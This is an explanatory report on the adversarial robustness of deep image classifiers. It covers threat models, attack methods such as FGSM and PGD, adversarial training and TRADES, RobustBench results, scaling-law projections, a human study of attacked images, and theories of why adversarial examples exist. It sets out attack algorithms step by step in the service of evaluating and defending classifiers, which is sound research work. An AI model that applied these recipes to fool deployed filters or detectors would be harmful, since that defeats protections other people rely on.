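# Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Classifiers, and Image Regions in Adversarial Perturbations

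## What is an adversarial example, and when is a classifier called robust?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "airplane". The most accurate ones are deep neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labeled pictures. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed so that a classifier mislabels it, even though the correct label stays the same. People often cannot see the change. A classifier is called robust if no change of a stated kind and size makes it err. This standard is demanding because it covers every such change, including those nobody has thought to try.

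Researchers have known of this weakness in deep networks since 2013 and have not removed it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard network labels 94.78% of its test images correctly, but none once an attacker can shift each color value by up to about 3% of its range. Special training has produced much more robust networks, but Salvatore et al. judge that even these are far less robust than human vision.

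In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give three reasons to study adversarial robustness. First, some people would gain from fooling a classifier, such as a user trying to get an indecent picture past a filter. They find the common example of an altered road sign less compelling, since few attackers would profit from confusing a self-driving car. Second, attacks can find rare failures that ordinary testing misses. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million such trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Third, it is a scientific puzzle that networks that match people on ordinary pictures do much worse than people under attack.

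### How a network turns a picture into an answer

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each consisting of three numbers for red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format each number runs from 0 to 255, and programs commonly divide it by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Photographs from the larger collection ImageNet usually enter a network at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The network receives only this list of numbers, written x in the literature, which can be thought of as a single point in a space with 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions.

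The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to the results, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and people read these as the network's confidence in each class.

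Training sets the network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the network's confidence in the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program computes the loss's gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly, and then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

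An attacker also uses the gradient of the loss, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each color value. If the slope at some value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes all the slopes in one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the attacker doesn't have to test each value separately.

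### What an attacker may do

The perturbation δ is the change made to the picture x, and the classifier receives x + δ. Since δ is a list of thousands of numbers, its size is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every color value change at once by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²). Under an ℓ2 limit, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2.3 steps each.

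The largest perturbation size allowed is called the budget, ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes as the most widely used benchmark in the field. It fixes the budget for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and for ImageNet at 4/255 in ℓ∞. The budget has to be small enough that the original label stays correct. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform gray. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, a result that reflects the weakness of its attack more than the robustness of its classifier.

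Real attackers don't have to respect an ℓ∞ limit, and a harmless change, such as shifting an image sideways, can be large under either norm. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a classifier that fails under these narrow conditions will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Passing is therefore necessary for robustness in any wider sense, but far from sufficient.

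A budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The threat model should also define success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes this stricter condition as C(x′) = y\*, where C(x′) is the classifier's label for the changed image and y\* is the label the attacker wants. Sometimes only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. For example, a malware writer wants a detector to classify malware as harmless, but gains nothing if it classifies harmless software as malware.

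Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker has the complete network, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and observe scores or labels. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) places "gray-box" access between them and adds "no-box" for an attacker who cannot even send queries. Most evaluations assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Another reason is that a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so robustness against full knowledge implies robustness against partial knowledge, but not the reverse.

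Keeping a classifier's internals secret also offers limited protection, because a perturbation made against one classifier often fools another, a property called transfer. An attacker who can't see the target's internals can train a substitute network, make a perturbation against it, and try that perturbation on the target.

### The first examples and the fast gradient sign method

Research on deliberately misleading inputs predates the current generation of networks. Carlini and colleagues trace it back to 2004, and spam filters were an early subject. For deep networks, it began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which also introduced the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a label they had chosen. Their best-known figure shows ordinary pictures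 that the network labels "ostrich" after such changes. On ImageNet, the altered pictures could be indistinguishable from the originals to the eye. The same altered picture often misled networks with a different design or different training data, so the errors were hard to attribute to an accident in one network's training.

Their search was slow, since it solved a fresh optimization problem for every picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

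x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and uses backpropagation to find the slope of that loss with respect to every color value. The attacker then raises each color value by ε if its slope is positive and lowers it by ε if its slope is negative, regardless of the slope's size. Finally, the attacker resets any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of that range.

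For small changes under an ℓ∞ budget, the best single step uses only the sign of each slope and ignores its size. The loss rises by roughly the sum of slope times change over all the color values. The budget limits each value separately, so each term of the sum is largest when its value moves the full distance in the direction of its slope, however small the slope is. Under an ℓ2 budget, the values share one allowance, so the best single step is proportional to the gradient.

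Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in these wrong answers. This ε is a quarter of the full range of pixel values, so the change is large and visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On ImageNet, a much smaller step, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, changed the classification made by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

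### Why so many small changes add up

How can a change of 3% per color value matter so much? The arithmetic is easiest for a linear classifier, which has a single layer and decides by the sign of one weighted sum, w·x. Suppose the picture has 3,072 numbers, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. The attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers the rest. Each contributes 0.0314 × 0.01 to the score, all the contributions point the same way, and the total is

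ε · Σ|wᵢ| = 0.0314 × 30.72 ≈ 0.96.

If a coin flip instead decides whether each color value moves up or down by 8/255, the contributions are as large as before, but about half of them cancel the other half. The average change in the score is zero, and its standard deviation is ε · √(Σwᵢ²), or about 0.017. With a perturbation of the same size, the attacker changes the score by about 55 times that standard deviation, a ratio equal to the square root of 3,072. For the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet picture, the ratio would be 388. Weights of unequal size lower it somewhat (to about 44 for 3,072 weights drawn from a normal distribution), but it still grows with the square root of the dimension. Adding random noise to pictures is therefore a poor test of robustness, because the coin flips would have to produce a change 55 standard deviations from the average to match the attacker.

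In the same example, the choice of norm affects whether an attack succeeds. If a picture's score is 0.5 and the classifier errs when the score falls below zero, an ℓ∞ attacker needs to change each value by only about 4/255, well within the budget of 8/255. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can lower the score by at most 0.28 and fails. The classifier is therefore robust at this picture under the ℓ2 threat model but not under the ℓ∞ one, so "robust" has a definite meaning only when the threat model is specified.

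Real linear classifiers behave as the sum predicts. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because these networks are also close to linear, but this is open to dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) follows the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and finds that it crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, more than lines in random directions tend to cross. The counting argument shows how much a coordinated perturbation can gain in high dimensions, but does not by itself explain why deep networks fail.

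### Projected gradient descent

If the network's output doesn't change linearly as the picture is altered, the gradient computed at the original picture soon becomes inaccurate. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. (The name comes from optimization, where one usually minimizes a function; here the attacker maximizes the loss.) Mądry and colleagues made the following form standard for ℓ∞ budgets.

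1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding a different random amount between −ε and ε to each color value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every color value by a fixed step α in the direction of the sign of its slope.
4. Project: pull any value that is now more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keep everything between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from the second step.

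In symbols, with Π for the projection,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

With a budget of 8, a color value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may range from 92 to 108. Suppose the step is 2, the random start puts the value at 105, and the slope of the loss is positive. The first step raises the value to 107. The second would raise it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. If changes in the other values then make the slope negative, the next step lowers it to 106. The fast gradient sign method cannot make that correction because it takes only one step. A targeted attack computes the loss for the desired label and changes the image to reduce it.

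PGD is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would find much better ones, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows, however, that PGD's results depend heavily on the step size and that a run can stall after a few iterations, so using many steps does not guarantee a strong attack.

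One can also look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, without fixing a budget. For a linear classifier, this is the perpendicular from the picture to the boundary between the classes, and its ℓ2 length is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where b is a constant that the classifier adds to w·x. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this formula to a linear approximation of the network, moves to the resulting point, and repeats until the answer changes. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the picture's length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. Part of that gap is an artifact of measuring in ℓ2, because the fast gradient sign method is built for ℓ∞ budgets and changes every value by the full amount. Even so, testing with a weak attack can make a network seem much more robust than it is.

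### Robust accuracy, and why attacks overstate it

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. For N test pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and with F(x) for the class that has the highest score,

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ F(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

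where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Leaving the picture alone is one of the allowed perturbations, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

Robustness requires the classifier to withstand every perturbation δ within the budget, and nobody can try them all. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact number of robust pictures is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known and most experts doubt that one exists. In practice, evaluators run attacks and count the pictures on which all of them fail. A successful attack proves that a picture is not robust, but when every attack fails, a perturbation that works may still exist. The count therefore includes every robust picture plus an unknown number of others, so it is an upper bound on the true number.

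Mądry and colleagues report results for one CIFAR-10 network that show how loose the bound can be. They had hardened the network by adversarial training (training on attacked pictures). The results compare different attacks on this network, all with a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞.

| Attack | Gradients taken from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
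| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a second network trained in the same way | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on ordinary pictures | 86.0% |

An evaluator who used only perturbations transferred from the ordinary copy would have reported 86% accuracy and concluded that the problem was nearly solved. All the figures in the table are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but only the lowest is of much use, and a better attack might lower it further.

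Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. They also give an example in which the attack was at fault. Dividing all of a network's scores by the same positive number doesn't change its answers, so its true robust accuracy stays the same. For one published network, the gradient of the loss was exactly zero at almost every color value, so PGD had no gradient to use there. Dividing the scores restored nonzero gradients, and the measured robustness dropped.

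A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the classifier's answer for a given picture. The share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For large networks, the gap between this bound and the upper bound from attacks is often wide.

### Regions of the image

The definitions so far treat δ as a list of numbers, but each number has a position in the image, and these positions seem to matter. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, studied perturbations that alter only a few pixels and observed that these pixels tend to coincide with meaningful features of the image. Perturbations can involve image regions in three ways. A perturbation can contain a faint copy of part of the image, so that someone who looked at δ alone would recognize an outline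 from the original. An attacker can also leave chosen regions, such as a face, untouched, so that δ is zero there. Or the perturbation can store a region that somebody has covered up, so that a person with the right procedure can recover it while the classifier still errs.

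## How robust are the best image classifiers now, and how were they trained?

In a 2 April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, the most robust classifier correctly labels 93.68% of unaltered test images and 73.71% under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They used adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues had in 2017, but with a much larger network and 300 million computer-generated images.

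### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each picture that the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over pictures x with correct labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the previous section, and the training program approximates it with PGD. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem. One training step then goes as follows.

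1. Take a batch of labeled pictures and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD on the pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 each.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using the original labels.
4. Change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, then throw the attacked pictures away.

The program must compute new perturbations at every step because the weights keep changing. A network trained on a fixed set of attacked images could learn to resist those perturbations and still fail on others. In the last step, the program treats δ as a constant, even though the worst δ depends on the weights. This is valid if the attack found the maximum, so a weak attack during training can produce a network that resists only weak attacks.

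Most of the computation happens in the second step. Bartoldson and colleagues measure it in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the pictures through the network. Computing the slopes for all the weights takes about as much work as two forward passes, so an ordinary training step takes three in total. A PGD step takes one forward pass, plus about one more to compute the slopes for the picture alone, so ten PGD steps take 20. The rest of the training step takes another seven in their setup, which brings the total to 27, or nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

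### What TRADES changes

Plain adversarial training computes the loss only on attacked pictures. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, splits the loss into a term for ordinary accuracy and a term for stability:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

Here p(x) is the network's list of confidences for the picture x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) for two lists p and q, which is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term rewards the correct answer on the clean picture. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes any change in the network's confidences under attack, whether or not the original answer was right.

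Suppose a network with two classes gives a cat picture 90% confidence for "cat", and an attack reduces this to 60%. Plain adversarial training assigns a loss of −log 0.6, or about 0.51. Under TRADES, the first term is −log 0.9, about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total is about 1.24, and most of it comes from the drop in confidence. If the network had been 60% confident before and after the attack, the divergence would be zero and the loss would be 0.51 under either method.

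TRADES also accounts for part of the extra seven forward passes, since it needs the network's output on both the clean and the attacked picture. On RobustBench, the TRADES entry has a robust accuracy of 53.08%, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture. The TRADES entry's clean accuracy is about two points lower. The comparison slightly favors TRADES because its entry uses a smaller attack budget, 7.9/255.

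### More pictures, real and synthetic

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and the largest gains in robustness since 2019 have come from networks trained on additional pictures. The table below lists selected entries from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard of 2 April 2026. All the networks are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. The first number in each name gives the network's depth and the second gives its width.

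| Year | Network | Pictures added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 28-10, ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2018 | 34-10, Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 34-10, TRADES | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
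| 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Five of these rows use the same architecture, the 70-16. Its robust accuracy rose from 57.14% without added images to 70.69% with 50 million synthetic ones, and its clean accuracy rose by eight points. The training recipes also differ between these rows, so the added images may not account for the whole gain. But the two 2020 rows come from a single paper, and the model trained with extra photographs has almost nine points higher robust accuracy than the one trained without them.

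The synthetic pictures come from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. A diffusion model can produce as many pictures as the trainer wants, but the supply of suitable photographs is limited. It is less certain why synthetic pictures help robustness so much. A robust network has to give the right answer throughout a region around each picture, and Bartoldson and colleagues connect their results to the idea that this takes many more examples than ordinary accuracy does.

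The quality of the synthetic pictures matters as well as their number. The 2023 entry used an improved diffusion model and scored 4.6 points higher than the better 2021 entry with half as many synthetic pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues measure quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero when they match. They produced training sets with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65 by changing the generator and its number of steps. They trained their record network on seven synthetic pictures for every real one. Another of their networks, trained only on synthetic pictures, reached 71.7%, more than the 2023 entry.

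### Progress on the leaderboards

A copy of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* from around the end of 2020 lists 65.87% as the best result on CIFAR-10. The record had risen about 22 points in under three years. It rose less than eight points over the next four years and had not changed again by April 2026, when the table had no entries published after 2024. The table alone doesn't show whether progress has stalled or researchers have stopped submitting networks. One 2024 entry first scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a later attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

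Robust networks now lose less accuracy on clean images than they used to. The network of Mądry and colleagues was almost eight points less accurate on clean images than the table's standard network, while the current leader is only about one point less accurate. However, the standard network's own accuracy is modest, since Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%.

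Accuracy is much lower with more classes. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and the leading network in RobustBench's table of 3 April 2026 reaches 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 75.22% accuracy on clean images. It was trained with 50 million synthetic images.

Croce and colleagues list a best robust accuracy of 59.68% for ImageNet in a copy of their software's page from 22 May 2026. That network gets 78.62% on clean images. A standard network on the list gets 76.52% on clean images and 0% under attack. The perturbation budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR budget, so the ImageNet figure would be lower at the CIFAR setting. The best ImageNet entry from 2020 has 38.14% robust accuracy, and the top two entries, both from 2023, are 0.12 points apart.

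These numbers all apply to one kind of change. The CIFAR-10 leader reaches 84.97% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, but it can do harm on some changes outside the threat model. Croce and colleagues tested three adversarially trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The networks labeled between 22.0% and 38.8% of the pictures correctly, compared with 74.4% for a standard network.

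### How far could more computing power go?

If larger networks and more pictures keep helping, one could simply continue. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this would go by fitting a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as training grows. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million weights on sets of 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. Their main formula, with N for the number of weights and D for the number of training pictures, is

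loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third stays constant unless image quality improves. The loss is the TRADES loss on test images, and a separate linear fit converts it into accuracy under a PGD attack: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

Their record network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million pictures, including some repeats. At an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. They add up to a loss of 0.70, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, close to the measured 73.71%. The third term makes up about four fifths of the loss, and larger networks and training sets would not reduce it. Removing the first two terms would raise accuracy to about 84%. With perfect synthetic pictures (an FID of zero), the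 third term would be 0.48, and accuracy would level off near 90% as networks and training sets grew.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is several hundred million times the computation used for their record, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading AI chips. They conclude that progress requires better algorithms and architectures.

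The formula was more immediately useful for deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data. According to the formula, the two should grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computation should make each about ten times larger. By this rule, the 2023 record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third as large and reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher.

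The 90% ceiling is less certain than the short-range predictions, which held up well, even for two image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues left out of the fit. The ceiling is an extrapolation far beyond any network they trained, based on one dataset and one family of networks. It also depends on the formula. A second version, which fits the low-quality images better, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same conversion would then put the ceiling near 87%. Neither version accounts for new training methods.

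### Can people still read the attacked pictures?

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore examined the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of their research group labeled each attacked picture and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labeled the attacked pictures.

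The three people labeled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly on average, and each did at least 21% worse than on the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label the other 7,371 test pictures, on which the attack had failed. This gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the full attacked test set, close to the predicted ceiling.

A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four participants, GPT-4 included, labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, as when an attack had made a horse look like a dog. The rest did not clearly show anything. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

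These 727 pictures are a problem for the benchmark because it assumes that changes within a budget of 8/255 leave the original labels correct, and for about 7% of the test set they apparently do not. The problem grows as networks become more robust. An attack can fool a standard network with changes that mean nothing to people, but to fool a robust network it more often has to change what the picture seems to show. Some pictures used in adversarial training may also no longer match their labels, in which case the network is learning wrong labels.

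Still, 90.46% is a rough estimate, and it doesn't measure human robustness, because the people saw pictures optimized to fool the network. Three colleagues are a small sample, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures. The match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck, since attacking a different network would have produced different pictures. The study does give good reason to doubt that 100% is attainable on this benchmark. But invalid pictures don't explain most of the network's errors, because 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures that fooled it passed the validity test.

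### Adding noise and a filter

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) claim similar robustness for much less computation in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*. They process every picture before the network receives it, during both training and use. They first add random Gaussian noise to each color value, with a standard deviation of about 46 on the 0–255 scale, compared with the attacker's limit of 8. Then they apply a bilateral filter many times. This filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors and gives little weight to neighbors of a very different color, so it smooths surfaces but keeps edges.

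Their argument for combining filtering with noise is geometric. The network misclassifies some set of points around each picture. An ideal filter pulls an attacked picture back toward the original, so an attack survives only if this set reaches close to the original, which even a thin region can do. Noise moves the attacked picture in a random direction, which usually takes it out of a thin region but not a thick one. To beat both defenses, an attacker needs a region that is both close to the original and thick. The argument assumes a filter that leaves clean pictures unchanged, which Stalder and colleagues admit no real filter does.

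In a small network without adversarial training, the filter alone raised accuracy under a PGD-type attack from 0.2% to 1.0%, and noise alone raised it to 25.5%. Together they raised it to 36.5%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. But on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, noise alone did about as well as the combination.

With adversarial training added, Stalder and colleagues' largest network reached 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack. They claim second place on AutoAttack and third place overall, with about 35% of the leading network's training computation and half as many weights. The network's random noise makes each gradient unreliable, so a suitable attack averages the gradient over several draws of the noise (expectation over transformation). AutoAttack with this averaging lowered accuracy to 73.00%, just below the two leading entries on RobustBench. Clean accuracy is 90.12%,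 about 3.6 points below the leader's. The ranks come from the paper's own comparison because RobustBench accepts defenses that use randomness only if they come with a proof.

Stalder and colleagues designed an attack against their own method that skips the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone, reasoning that the noise averages out to zero. That would be exact for a linear filter, but a bilateral filter is not linear, so a better attack of this kind may exist. Among their adversarially trained networks, they ran the attack only on the smaller ones, not on the one that reached 74.32%. Under this attack, their method still improved robust accuracy on the smaller networks, but its large advantage at budgets above 8/255 mostly disappeared. They suspect that some of that advantage came from gradient masking, which makes gradients less useful to the attacker without removing the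 adversarial examples.

The size of the gain is also uncertain because Stalder and colleagues' baselines are weak. Their version of a standard network, WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images, reached 64.40% without the noise and filter, while the best published version reached 67.73%. With the noise and filter, theirs reached 70.9% under the averaged attack, a gain of 6.5 points over their own baseline or about 3 over the published one. They could not explain why their baselines fell short. The result is promising for training with less compute, but because it was measured under the averaged attack, it does not clearly improve on the record.

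### Transformers and large pretrained models

On ImageNet, the leading networks are no longer all convolutional. The top entry is a Swin-L, a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on others. But the change of architecture accounts for little of the progress. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) contributed both a Swin-L with 59.56% and a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L, with 58.48%, according to the list by Croce and colleagues. Training and smaller design choices seem to matter more. One vision transformer, the ViT-B, rose from 34.40% in 2022 to 54.66% in 2023 with a new training recipe and a few convolutional layers added at its input. On CIFAR-10, the best entry built only on a transformer has 57.58%, about 16 points behind the leading WideResNet.

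Researchers in this field have long used pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of pictures. A 2019 entry on the CIFAR-10 table used it to reach 54.92%, well above most of its contemporaries. But neither that table nor the ImageNet list mentions a CLIP-type encoder, which learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so the leaderboards can't show whether training on that scale would raise the record.

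In the human study, GPT-4 correctly labeled 44.12% of the 2,629 attacked pictures, compared with 64% for people, even though the attack had targeted a different network. Bartoldson and colleagues warn against treating even this result as robustness. An attacker with access to GPT-4's gradients could search for perturbations that fool it directly, and its accuracy could then be much lower.

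## Why do small perturbations change a classifier's answer, and must they?

Adversarial training makes networks more robust, but it doesn't explain why ordinary networks are fragile. Salvatore and colleagues find no consensus on why adversarial examples exist, more than ten years after their discovery. Some explanations concern the shape of the boundary between classes and others concern what a network learns from its training images, so more than one could be right.

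### Near-linear behavior in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this sensitivity to near-linear behavior, which lets thousands of tiny changes add up to a large change in a class score. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved a matching theorem for linear classifiers. They compared the ℓ2 length of the shortest perturbation that changes an answer with that of the longest random perturbation that changes it at most 1% of the time. The random perturbation is longer by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

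Their formulas put this factor between about 9 and 19 for handwritten digits of 784 pixels. Fawzi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 4s from 5s, with every picture scaled to a length of 1. An adversarial perturbation of length 0.08 was enough on average to fool a linear classifier, but the same classifier tolerated random perturbations of up to 0.97, about 12 times as long. The gap was similar for a nonlinear classifier built on third-degree polynomials, where the two lengths were 0.24 and 2.51.

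Linearity does not easily explain why multi-step attacks work so much better than single-step ones. If the loss were linear within the budget, the fast gradient sign method would find the best perturbation, and a multi-step attack such as PGD could not improve on it. Salvatore and colleagues take PGD's advantage as a sign that the network's nonlinearity matters.

High dimension isn't sufficient either. Suppose someone doubles a picture's resolution by replacing every pixel with four copies, and gives each copy the original pixel's weight. The attacker can now change the score four times as much, but the unattacked picture's score is also four times as large, so the attack needs the same change per pixel as before. Tanay and Griffin (2016) used small constructed problems to argue against the linear explanation, and proposed a different one.

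### Tilted decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the set of points where two classes have the same score. Natural pictures vary a lot in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. Tanay and Griffin argued that a boundary can separate the training pictures perfectly and still pass very close to them if it is tilted toward a direction in which the pictures barely vary.

A two-dimensional example shows how a small perturbation can fool a classifier that labels every unmodified picture correctly. Suppose every cat has the coordinates (1, 0), every dog has (−1, 0), and the classifier decides by the sign of x₁ + k·x₂. Since x₂ is always zero, accuracy is perfect for every k, so it cannot be used to choose between them. But the distance from a cat to the decision boundary is 1/√(1 + k²), which is 1 for k = 0 and only about 0.02 for k = 50. With k = 50, an attacker can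 get a cat labeled as a dog by changing x₂ by about 0.02 and x₁ hardly at all, although cats and dogs do not differ in x₂.

On this view, tilting is a form of overfitting, and the remedy is regularization, a training penalty that discourages weights the task does not need. Jetley, Lord and Torr point out in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) that nobody knows whether such a remedy exists for deep networks. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Stutz and colleagues that some adversarial examples stay within the set of natural-looking pictures, so leaving that set cannot explain every adversarial example.

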